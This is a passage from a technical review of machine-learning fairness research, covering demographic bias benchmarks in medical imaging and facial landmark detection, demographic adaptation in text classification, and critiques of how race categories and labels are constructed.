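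A gap on this task may also have little to do with demographics. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction* (Parte, Valle and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of age, gender and race from those of the photographs. Head pose and image resolution mattered far more than any demographic attribute, and once the researchers accounted for them, gaps by gender and race disappeared. UTKFace photographs vary widely in pose and lighting, so if one group's photographs were taken from harder angles, a method that aligned the groups would be correcting for camera position.

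Landmark detection models show accuracy gaps on hand X-rays under more controlled conditions. The review *Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* (2022) reports that three landmark models all did best on Black patients and worst on Asian patients. *Are X-ray Landmark Detection Models Fair?* used two datasets with balanced groups and still found unequal results. For hands, the study's project page gives an average difference in success rates of 4.5 percentage points, but 20 points for some wrist landmarks.

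### From one attribute to another

A method that reduces bias between men and women might also reduce bias between age groups. Iurada and colleagues tested this by training models to detect eye bags while ignoring gender, then comparing their predictions for younger and older people. AFN and DANN did better than ordinary training and came close to models trained with age labels. However, models trained to ignore age did no better than ordinary training when their predictions for men and women were compared.

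On the project page for *Advancing Fairness in Visual Learning*, Iurada specifies that the result was judged by the distance to the optimum. This distance also shrinks when both groups gain equally, so a better score for age groups does not establish that the age gap narrowed. The landmark results are clearer, because models trained to be fair across skin tones narrowed the gap between age groups, and vice versa.

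Iurada and colleagues suggest that this happened because pigmentation and shadows on the skin are related to how old a person looks. But a correlation between two attributes is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why transfer worked in only one direction for eye bags. Another possibility is that the methods act as general regularizers, which would help any groups whose errors come from overfitting. Schumann and colleagues had earlier found that fairness transferred in some experiments but not in others. A developer who has corrected for one attribute therefore still has to test the others.

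### Ordinary training across ten medical datasets

*MEDFAIR* covers a much wider range of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans, heart scans and photographs of the retina. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, which ranged in size from 110 to 370,955 images. They compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including oversampling, separate heads for each group, three adversarial or related methods, group DRO and SWAD. They defined the groups by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time.

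They first studied how to use validation data to choose among the many candidate models that training produces, which differ in settings and stopping points. Many papers hardly mention this choice. The usual rule is to pick the model with the best overall performance. An alternative is to consider only Pareto-efficient models and pick the one with the highest AUC for its worst-served group. A third rule is to pick the model whose group AUCs are closest to the best that any candidate reached for each group.

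For models from ordinary training, the choice of rule made a significant difference. The Pareto rule ranked about 1.5 out of three on average for worst-group AUC, compared with 2.5 for the usual rule, and it did not significantly reduce overall AUC. A hospital could therefore improve results for its worst-served group without changing the training method.

Zong and colleagues then used the Pareto rule for every method. They ranked the 11 methods on each combination of dataset and attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUC, the gap in AUC or overall AUC. The same was true on data from another hospital or scanner, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training fell below it.

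This is weaker than showing that the methods have no effect. If the test used all 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, two methods' average ranks would have to differ by about 3.4 places out of 11 to be significant. The comparison of selection rules has only three options, so a difference of about 0.7 would be enough. The test also ignores the size of a difference, so a gain of 0.1 points counts as much as a gain of 10.

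SWAD ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC. It averages the network's weights over part of training to find a solution that small weight changes barely affect, and it does not use group labels. Zong and colleagues suggest that this is why it did well on such varied data. Oversampling addresses unequal group sizes and some other methods address misleading correlations, but a real dataset can have both problems and mistaken labels too. SWAD sometimes widened the gap between groups while improving predictions for every group. Zong and colleagues would accept that in diagnosis, where improving one patient's result does not make another's worse, but would give more weight to equality when groups compete for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds.

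### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six methods, four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). They measured how much the groups differed in the rate of the error most likely to harm patients. That error is usually missing a disease, but for the label "no finding" it is declaring a sick patient healthy.

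Ordinary training produced large gaps between groups. For example, the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar overall AUC. Models whose features encoded more about the patient's group tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the paper gives.

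The researchers then applied the models to X-rays from five other collections, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lungs, by sex and race combined).

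A simple identity shows how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2)

In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that could not have been predicted from the gap at Stanford.

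A change of equipment can have a similar effect. When Tian and colleagues moved a model for outlining parts of the retina to a different imaging technique, its overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.89 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the best- and worst-served racial groups grew from 0.020 to 0.037. The worst-served group also changed from Asian to white patients, so a correction aimed at Asian patients would have missed the white patients.

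Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model using only data from the original hospital in Boston. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the group led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six methods, DANN had the lowest average gap at new sites. These results are the best evidence from the three benchmarks for hiding the group, and they concern hospitals whose data was not used in training.

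The reported p-values, which are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the strength of the evidence. A rank-sum test that compares 42 results with 42 others can't produce a value below about 10⁻²⁴, however consistent the results are. The test apparently treated 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 settings as separate observations, so taking more resamples would have lowered the p-value further. Of the five outside collections, only Stanford's recorded race, so just 8 of the 42 settings involve race, alone or combined with sex.

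### Newer models

Recent benchmarks test foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and others then adapt. *FairMedFM* (2024) covers 20 of them for medical images, with 17 datasets and six methods for reducing unfairness. According to the paper, unfairness can enter through the original training data, the adaptation or the way people use the model. A hospital that downloads a foundation model usually has no control over the original training data, but it can influence how the model is adapted and used. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to large vision-language models, which take images and text together. By its standard of fairness without harm, a method fails if it narrows a gap between groups by making predictions worse for one of them.

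### Why the verdicts differ

| | Iurada and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Faces, chest X-rays, skin | Ten medical datasets | Mainly chest X-rays |
| Main measure | Accuracy in each group | AUC in each group | Gap in one type of error |
| Settings tried for ordinary training | Apparently one | Several | 12 |
| Choice of model | Worst-group accuracy | Pareto rule | Worst-group AUC, then several other rules |
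| Statistical comparison | Averages of three runs | Tests on ranks across datasets | Correlations and resampling |

One reason is a difference in tuning. Iurada and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method's own parameters, such as the strength of the adversarial loss. Ordinary training has no such parameters, and they appear to have run it with a single learning rate, so the other methods had many more chances to do well on the validation data. The other two benchmarks also tuned ordinary training.

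The benchmarks also had different aims. Iurada and colleagues looked for methods that beat ordinary training on each dataset, and found some every time, but the successful methods varied by dataset. Zong and colleagues tested whether any single method wins consistently. A method that ranks first on faces and sixth on skin can look good in Iurada's kind of study and unremarkable in Zong's. Iurada's benchmark is also too small to establish a consistent winner. It compares 17 methods, counting ordinary training, on three datasets, so average ranks would have to differ by about 14 places out of a possible 16 to be significant.

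The type of image matters too. *Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* reports that methods from fair face recognition lose their effectiveness in healthcare. That fits Iurada's results, where the adversarial method fell from second on faces to sixth on skin, and those of *MEDFAIR*, where the highest-ranked method was again one that ignores groups.

*MEDFAIR*'s results may differ from Yang's at the original hospital mainly because the two studies measured different things. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, whereas the rate of missed cases also depends on the threshold. Suppose that among old patients, the scores of the sick are spread evenly from 40 to 100 and those of the healthy from 10 to 70, and that both ranges are 10 points lower among young patients. The AUC is the same in both groups, but a shared threshold of 50 misses 17% of sick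 old patients and 33% of sick young ones.

Adding 10 points to every young patient's score closes this gap. A method that makes the groups' scores alike could do the same. Yang and colleagues would then record a large improvement, while Zong and colleagues would record none. The model would find more of the sick young patients but would be no better at telling them from healthy ones, and the share of healthy young patients with a false alarm would rise from 17% to 33%.

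Such a shift can also make the scores less accurate as estimates of risk. For the label "no finding", Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller error gaps between groups had larger calibration gaps. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. A doctor who uses only the model's yes-or-no answer might accept the larger calibration gaps, but one who reads the score as a probability could overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for another.

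## Do gains in text classification come from demographic information?

Several of the methods that did best on medical images ignored the patients' groups, so beating ordinary training doesn't prove that information about groups helped. Research on text tests this more directly. Early studies found that using an author's gender or age slightly improved classification. Later researchers trained a comparison model on the same texts without the demographic labels, and it achieved most of the same gains.

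### Early gains from author demographics

Men and women can use the same word differently, which is an example of concept shift. *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media* (Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky, 2013) found that women on Twitter were more likely to use "weakness" positively, as in "Chocolate is my weakness!", while men were more likely to use it negatively.

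Their classifier counted opinion words whose meaning depended on the author's gender, alongside ordinary word features. Its F1 (which combines precision and recall) for telling positive tweets from negative ones rose by a relative 2.5% in English, 2% in Spanish and 1.5% in Russian. Adding gender as a single yes-or-no feature was not enough to produce these gains. Some of the words with the largest gender differences may be flukes. In many of the published examples, the gender difference in how often a word was positive is exactly 1.0 or about 0.7, as one would expect from words that occur only a few times.

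Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, trained one classifier on women's reviews and another on men's, each with its own word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and compared them with a classifier trained on a mixture. The reviews came from the website Trustpilot and were written in Danish, French, German, and British and American English. A second experiment did the same for reviewers under 35 and over 45. The tasks were to predict a review's sentiment, its topic, and either the reviewer's age (in the gender experiment) or gender (in the age experiment).

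The separate models did slightly better in 23 of 30 comparisons. For sentiment, average F1 rose from 61.9 to 62.2 with models for each gender and from 55.9 to 56.4 with models for each age group. Eight of the 23 improvements were statistically significant. The mixed model was significantly better in one comparison, topic classification of German reviews by age group (56.9 against 55.4).

Hovy also trained the mixed embeddings on no more text than each group's embeddings. This isolates the effect of mixing the groups, but someone who pooled the data in practice would have about twice as much text, which might raise the score by more than half a point.

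### Author attributes as domains

According to Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, Lynn and colleagues took the next step in 2017 by proposing "user factor adaptation", which treats author attributes as domains, and applying a version of Daumé's method of copying features. But they inferred the attributes from the users' own texts. Huang and Paul point out that this makes the results hard to interpret, because the groups then depend on the same words that the classifier reads. Huang and Paul instead inferred gender and age from profile photographs, which introduces other errors, and took locations from users' profiles.

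They first checked whether different words predict the label in different groups. For each group, they listed the 1,000 words and short phrases most closely associated with the label, then measured how much the lists overlapped.

| Dataset | Label | Documents | Overlap, gender | Overlap, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Whether the author had a flu vaccination | 9,800 | 64% | 64% |
| Amazon music reviews | Sentiment | 40,400 | 89% | 91% |
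| Yelp hotel reviews | Sentiment | 169,000 | 93% | 95% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Sentiment | 713,000 | 93% | 96% |

Huang and Paul take low overlap as a sign that groups express the same thing in different ways. But the overlap is lowest in the smallest dataset, where chance most affects which words make the lists. A word can also drop off one group's list just because that group uses it less often, which would be covariate shift. Splitting the authors at random and comparing the two halves' lists would show how much overlap to expect when the groups don't really differ.

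Their model is a neural network with several encoders, each of which reads the text word by word in both directions:

1. A private encoder computes features only for the main task, such as sentiment.
2. Another private encoder for each demographic attribute computes features for predicting that attribute.
3. A shared encoder computes features for every task.
4. The main classifier predicts the label from its private features and the shared ones.
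5. A demographic classifier predicts each attribute from that attribute's private features and the shared ones, while gradient reversal trains the encoders to make this harder.

The total loss is

L(label) + Σ α(k) · L(attribute k)

where α(k) sets the importance of each attribute. When the model adapts to all four attributes (gender, age, country and US region), an attribute that is easier to predict from text gets a larger weight. The finished classifier needs only the text.

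The shared encoder is meant to keep what works for everyone, while the private demographic encoders hold what is specific to a group. The design doesn't guarantee this. The reversal layer comes after the private demographic features and shared features are joined, so it seems to push demographic information out of both. It doesn't act on the main task's private encoder, which can still use signs of the author's group.

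The table shows F1 when each method adapted to all four attributes.

| Dataset | Best model without adaptation | Copied features | Adversarial training | Huang and Paul's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 87.9 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| Amazon | 79.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Hotels | 85.7 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Restaurants | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 |

Their model did best on three of the four datasets. The Twitter test set has only about 980 tweets, so its margin of error is around 2 points, but the 5.9-point gain on Amazon is too large to be chance.

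The gains probably have little to do with demographic information. On the Amazon reviews, Huang and Paul's full model, adapted only to gender, had an F1 of 84.4, compared with 77.6 for an ordinary network with the same kind of encoder. Without the shared encoder, their model had an F1 of 84.5. In that version, the gender task can affect the main classifier only through the word embeddings, yet the whole gain remains. Some other difference between the networks, such as an extra layer, may explain it. Training the full model with shuffled demographic labels would be a useful control.

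### The same reviews without the labels

Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022) ran a control of this kind in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*. The team, which included Hovy, used the Trustpilot reviews again, with the same two genders and two age groups. They started from a multilingual version of BERT, already trained on general text in 104 languages. They trained it further on 100,000 reviews from each gender, or 50,000 from each age group, and then fine-tuned it on other reviews to classify sentiment or topic.

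This training had two objectives. One was masked language modelling, in which the model guesses words that the researchers have hidden, here 15% of them. The other was to predict the author's gender or age group, which is the opposite of adversarial training because it rewards the model for encoding the group. One version predicted the group from the hidden words' positions, to capture differences in vocabulary. Another predicted it from a summary of the whole review, to capture more complex patterns. The combined loss was

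½ · [e^(−η₁) · L(words) + η₁] + ½ · [e^(−η₂) · L(group) + η₂]

The model learns η₁ and η₂ as it trains. For a given loss L, the best η is ln L, which gives that objective a weight proportional to 1/L. An objective with a large loss therefore can't dominate the other.

The control used masked language modelling on the same reviews, but without the demographic labels. The table shows F1 averaged over the five countries, on test sets with equal numbers of reviews from both groups.

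| Starting model | Task and groups | No extra training | Control | Group from hidden words | Group from whole review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Sentiment, gender | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| Multilingual | Topic, gender | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Multilingual | Sentiment, age | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Multilingual | Topic, age | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Single language | Sentiment, gender | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
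| Single language | Topic, gender | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Single language | Sentiment, age | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Single language | Topic, age | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

With the multilingual model, both demographic versions beat the original on every task, but most of the benefit came from training on reviews. For sentiment and gender, the control gained 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the better demographic version. For topic and gender, the control did slightly better than both demographic versions.

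### Language and subject matter

Extra training on reviews in four languages could also have made the multilingual model better at those languages, so Hung and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained for a single language from the start. Switching to these models raised F1 for sentiment and gender from 67.0 to 68.5 without any extra training, almost as large a gain as demographic training had produced.

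From this stronger starting point, the demographic versions did worse than the control on both age tasks. They still led by up to 0.6 points for sentiment and gender, but Hung and colleagues report that this lead was not statistically significant. Much of the lead came from France, where the control scored a point lower than the model with no extra training. In the other four countries, the average lead was at most 0.3 points.

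A further test used other English texts with demographic labels, instead of reviews, for the extra training: social media posts for gender and blog posts for age. If a model has learned how men and women write, some of the benefit should carry over from posts to reviews. On sentiment in American and British reviews, the English model had an average F1 of 69.7 before extra training. Training on reviews with gender labels raised this to 70.1, while training on social media posts with gender labels lowered it to 69.0. Blog posts with age labels raised F1 from 61.4 to 62.6, but the same posts without labels raised it to 62.7.

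Hung and colleagues also used a regression to predict each model's gain from the country, training method, type of text, starting model and group tested. For both gender tasks, leaving out the training method worsened the regression's predictions more than leaving out any other factor. They take this, together with the scores, as a sign that gender training generally helps and age training does not. But the control is one of the training methods, so the method can matter even if the demographic labels have no effect. For sentiment and gender, the regression gave a weight of 1.0 to predicting the group from hidden words and 0.8 to the control. If these weights are in F1 points, as the setup implies, the labels added only 0.2 points.

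The evidence better supports their final conclusion that demographic factors had a negligible effect and that most of the original gains came from language and domain, meaning the style and subject matter of reviews.

Demographic information could still be useful, because the extra training may have failed to teach it to the models. After fine-tuning to predict an author's age group on the reviews with sentiment labels, the multilingual control had an F1 of 62.5, while the two versions already trained to predict age had 60.0 and 60.5. For gender, all three scored about the same. Hung and colleagues therefore describe demographic adaptation as an unsolved problem. They tested only models similar to BERT and note that larger ones might behave differently.

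Demographic information may also be less useful to newer models. The word "weakness" is ambiguous on its own, but in "Chocolate is my weakness!" the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. A model that processes whole sentences can often identify the right meaning without information about the writer.

### When the annotator's group matters

The groups so far consisted of authors, but work on hate speech often considers annotators, the people who decide whether a comment is hateful. Two annotators can label the same comment differently, so information about the annotator can improve predictions even when a model captures the text's meaning perfectly. Results about annotators are therefore weak evidence about the value of knowing the author.

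Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, predicted individual annotators' labels with and without their demographics. They split about 50,000 comments into training and test data in 1,400 random ways and looked for patterns in how much adding demographics changed the AUC. Demographics helped more when annotators agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data, when the training set was larger, and when more of the test annotators' combinations of attributes had appeared in training. Together, these four properties explained 19% of the variation in the gain.

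The level of detail in the labels also mattered. Disagreement in the test data correlated with larger gains when Cai and Zafarani included annotators' "unclear" labels (0.26), but not when they removed them (0.01).

As a control, they shuffled the demographics among annotators, which keeps the extra input but breaks its link to the labels. The table shows AUC for two of the divisions.

| Test data | Classifier | Text only | Shuffled demographics | Real demographics |
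|---|---|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | Simple | 64.7% | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| High disagreement | Fine-tuned language model | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Low disagreement | Simple | 92.3% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Low disagreement | Fine-tuned language model | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

In the first row, the simple classifier performed clearly better with real demographics than with shuffled ones, so it learned something about annotators. But replacing it with a better text model raised AUC by 13 points, ten times the gain from adding demographics.

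Cai and Zafarani then designed a model that uses demographics mainly when the text leaves it uncertain. It adds a demographic correction r to the text model's scores:

final scores = text scores + α · r, with α = σ((u − τ)/T)

Here u is the text model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The threshold τ sets the uncertainty at which the correction takes effect, and T sets how gradually it does so. With the settings for one of their models (τ = 0.55 and T = 0.08), a comment that the text model considers 50% likely to be hateful gets more than 99% of the correction, while a comment it considers 95% likely to be hateful gets about 4% of it.

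This raised AUC from 87.1% to 87.4% on the large collection and from 71.6% to 75.7% on POPQUORN, a set of 1,500 comments chosen partly because annotators disagree about them. The correction helped most where annotators disagreed and could hurt performance where they all agreed. But on the large collection, AUC was slightly higher without the gate α (87.5%), so the benefit there came from the separate correction rather than from applying it selectively.

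The larger gain on POPQUORN may not come entirely from group differences. Cai and Zafarani used new annotators for testing on the large collection, but POPQUORN has only 262 annotators, and nearly all of them appear in both the training and test data. Each labelled about 35 training comments on average. A combination of attributes could therefore identify a particular person whose labels the model was trained on. Shuffling the demographics would also remove this identifying information, so the control can't show how much of the gain comes from group differences and how much from recognizing individuals.

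When Cai and Zafarani added the annotator's demographics to the prompts of three older language models, without further training, AUC fell in five of six tests.

### Average gains and group gaps

None of these results establishes that demographic information makes predictions fairer. Volkova, Hovy, and Huang and Paul report gains averaged over everyone, and Cai and Zafarani also measure overall performance. Hung and colleagues list F1 for each group but don't analyse the gaps. For sentiment, their multilingual model scored 68.4 on women's reviews and 65.7 on men's, a gap of 2.7 points. The gap was 2.3 points for the control and 2.4 and 2.7 for the two demographic versions, so the gender labels did not narrow it further. The gap differed more for topics by age group, at 3.4 points for the control and 2.2 for the version that used hidden words.

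Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, measured group gaps directly. Their method is for a developer who has demographic labels for one task but not for the task of interest. A single encoder serves both tasks, each with its own output layer, and training minimizes

L(target task) + L(other task) + λ · ε(other task)

The last term penalizes unequal treatment of groups in the other task. It is meant to make the target task fairer too, by changing the shared features.

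The measure ε is based on equalized odds. Among people with the same true label, it divides the rate at which one group receives a prediction by the rate for another group. ε is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio across all labels, predictions and pairs of groups. If a model misses 10% of positives in one group and 20% in another, the ratio is 2 and ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Miss rates of 1% and 2% give the same ratio. Rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 1.25, whose logarithm is only 0.22, so a model can appear fairer because it has become worse for everyone.

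This happened on one of the tasks. Aguirre and Dredze trained on Trustpilot reviews and compared ordinary training with a fairness penalty transferred from the other task. The table shows each group's F1, with ε in the last row.

| Group | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, transferred penalty | Topic, ordinary | Topic, transferred penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 35 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
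| Women over 45 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Men under 35 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| Men over 45 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| ε | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.86 |

For sentiment, ε fell by almost a third, but F1 fell in all four groups, which is levelling down. Applying the penalty directly to sentiment, using the authors' known attributes, raised F1 for three of the four groups but reduced ε only to 0.77. Anyone choosing by ε alone would therefore prefer the model that lowered F1 in every group. The topic results are better, because three groups gained and the lowest F1 rose from 85.7 to 88.1.

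The method can also combine attributes. With gender labels for one review task and age labels for the other, Aguirre and Dredze reached the lowest ε on both tasks, 0.58 for sentiment and 0.82 for topics, measured across all four combinations of gender and age.

Finding the cause of a fairness gain requires a control, as it does for average accuracy. In predicting hospital deaths from clinical notes, ε across genders was 0.25 with ordinary training and 0.19 with the transferred penalty. Training on both tasks without a fairness penalty lowered it to 0.17 and also raised F1, so the second task accounts for the improvement and the penalty added nothing.

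The penalty seems to have mattered more for detecting toxic posts, which were grouped by the ethnic group they were about, not by the ethnicity of their author or annotators. ε was 1.58 with ordinary training, 1.45 with two tasks and 0.80 with the penalty. But only about 35 of the 681 test posts concern Hispanic people. If a fifth of those are harmless, as in the test set overall, the false positive rate for that group depends on about seven posts, and a single changed prediction moves it by 14 percentage points.

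Aguirre and Dredze also tried to make a classifier of tweets' sentiment fairer across race by pairing it with less similar tasks. Penalizing gender differences in predicting hospital deaths reduced ε from 0.33 to 0.25, while penalizing racial differences in classifying toxic posts, a more closely related task, reduced it only to 0.28. A model seems unlikely to learn about dialects on Twitter from male and female patients' records, so a general regularizing effect, which Aguirre and Dredze consider part of the explanation, seems more plausible. They don't report results for pairing tweets with hospital deaths without the penalty, which would help to test this explanation.

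The method also needs some demographic labels for the target task, although it is meant for developers who have none. In the main experiments, Aguirre and Dredze chose among trained models by measuring ε on the target task's validation data, which requires those labels. In an appendix to a preprint of the same paper, Aguirre and Dredze (2023) instead chose the models with the lowest ε on the other task. On two of the four tasks they tested, the chosen models were less fair than ordinarily trained ones. They therefore recommend checking fairness on the target task itself.

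## What does the comparison with domains leave out?

Most experiments so far take the groups and labels in a dataset as given. This is reasonable when the domains are photographs and sketches, because the two are easy to tell apart and a dog is labeled a dog in both. But a person's recorded race or diagnosis comes from a form, a doctor or an algorithm, and a different procedure might have produced a different record.

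### Who decides which group a person belongs to

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when history and institutions create the categories. For example, US census interviewers decided people's race until 1960, when people began to state it themselves. A 1977 federal directive made "Hispanic" one of five standard groups. A 1997 revision made it an ethnicity separate from race and let people choose more than one race.

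"Race" also covers several measurements, which can differ for the same person. Below is part of a list that Hanna and colleagues adapt from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | A box ticked on a form | Rates of illness, population change |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, provision of health care |
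| Reflected race | Asking people what race others take them to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, provision of health care |

They leave genetic ancestry off the list because geneticists and sociologists have criticized the use of "race" to describe it. Gao and Cui's cancer study grouped patients by genetic ancestry, so its African American group is a different kind of category from one based on the race recorded on a form.

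Membership in a demographic group can depend on the outcome a model predicts. Hanna and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose a job or go to prison may later report a darker racial category, and people whose income rises may report a lighter one. When a model predicts unemployment, group membership could therefore be partly a result of unemployment.

Other studies infer each person's group. Huang and Paul had people judge 100 profile photographs to check the genders and ages that software had inferred from them. The judges agreed with the software on gender in 88% of cases and on age (30 and under, or over 30) in 68%. Agreement on age ranged from 56% to 92% across the four datasets. The judges were also guessing, and two of them disagreed about age in 15% of cases, so these figures don't show how accurate the software was.

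Huang and Paul point out that such mistakes don't affect their test results, because their classifier doesn't use the group at test time. That is true of average performance but not of a comparison between groups. If a share m of each inferred group really belongs to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to how well the model performs, then

measured gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

If every disagreement were a software error, and the errors were spread evenly across the inferred groups, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.6 points for gender and 3.6 for age.

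Wrong group labels can also cancel the benefit of separate parameters. In the two-threshold example (50 for A's 900 members and 60 for B's 100), suppose software mislabels 12% of each group. The people it labels B are then 88 members of B and 108 members of A, so the best threshold for them is 50, and B's error is back at 10%. A separate threshold helps here only if the software mislabels fewer than 10% of people.

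The best reply to this objection is that a group doesn't have to be a natural kind to be worth checking. Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories because race still affects how institutions treat people. They recommend choosing a measurement that suits the question, explaining how it assigns people to groups, and collecting more than one measurement if possible. For example, skin type is a sensible measurement for testing a skin-cancer model, while observed race is more useful for studying whether doctors treat patients differently. This answers much of the objection, although researchers often have to use whatever categories a dataset contains.

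### Dividing people without group labels

Environment inference, Creager and colleagues' method for dividing training data that lack group labels, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model.
2. Keep that model fixed and give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to maximize the IRM penalty, so that the same model output goes with different labels in the two environments.
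3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, usually with the waterbirds in front of water. Only 56 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.3% with ordinary training, 78.7% with environment inference and 84.6% with group DRO, which used the true group labels. In another test, on altered census data, race and sex predicted income in training, but the pattern reversed in the test data. Environment inference raised accuracy from 31.1% to 78.8%.

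The method trains the new model to avoid whatever feature the reference model relied on, so it works only if that feature was the wrong one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone aren't enough to determine which feature is the right one. In its example, the inputs are coloured digits from two environments, mixed together. A digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. Shape could be 75% reliable in both environments, with colour 80% reliable in one and 90% in the other. Or colour could be 85% reliable in both, with shape 80% reliable in one and 70% in the other. Both explanations produce the same mixed data.

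Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each explanation and tested models in a new environment, where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM with the true environments did well on both. Lin and colleagues suggest using other information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it, to help find the environments.

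Inferred environments can't replace demographic groups in an audit, even when they divide the data successfully. They may separate the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong, but auditors still need to know patients' race to find out whether the errors fall mostly on Black patients. Hanna and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm finds in data.

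### When the same label means different things

Accuracy compares predictions with recorded labels, so it can't reveal that the labels are wrong for one group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a serious case of this in US health care. A hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra appointments and attention from nurses. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

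Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

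Adapting to each group can make this worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $6,000 of spending a year for White patients and $4,500 for Black patients. (In the hospital's data, average spending divided by the average number of conditions was about $6,300 for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients.) Patients join the programme if their predicted cost is at least $18,000. A pooled model that uses only the number of conditions predicts the same cost for equally ill patients. Separate models for each group predict everyone's cost perfectly, so a White patient qualifies with three conditions while a Black patient needs four. The separate models have no accuracy gap, but they introduce a disparity in care that the less accurate pooled model didn't have.

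Leaving race out wouldn't necessarily have prevented this in the real algorithm. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, which also reflect how much care a patient received.

The obvious fix is to change the label. Including a prediction of chronic conditions in the model reduced the bias by 84%, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, a US health-policy foundation. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer had confirmed the original problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. With a better label, the methods for adapting to groups become useful again.

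Finding a better label requires a second measurement of what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and laboratory results. But these records also depend on access to care, since a doctor can't diagnose someone who never visits, so the true disparity may be larger than the measured one. Medical devices can also be less accurate for some groups. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin, missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black people. A model could predict the oximeter's reading equally well for everyone and still miss more of the Black patients who need oxygen.

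How much harm a biased label does also depends on whether the model can identify the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write a model's prediction for an image x as

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,a) · P(a|x)

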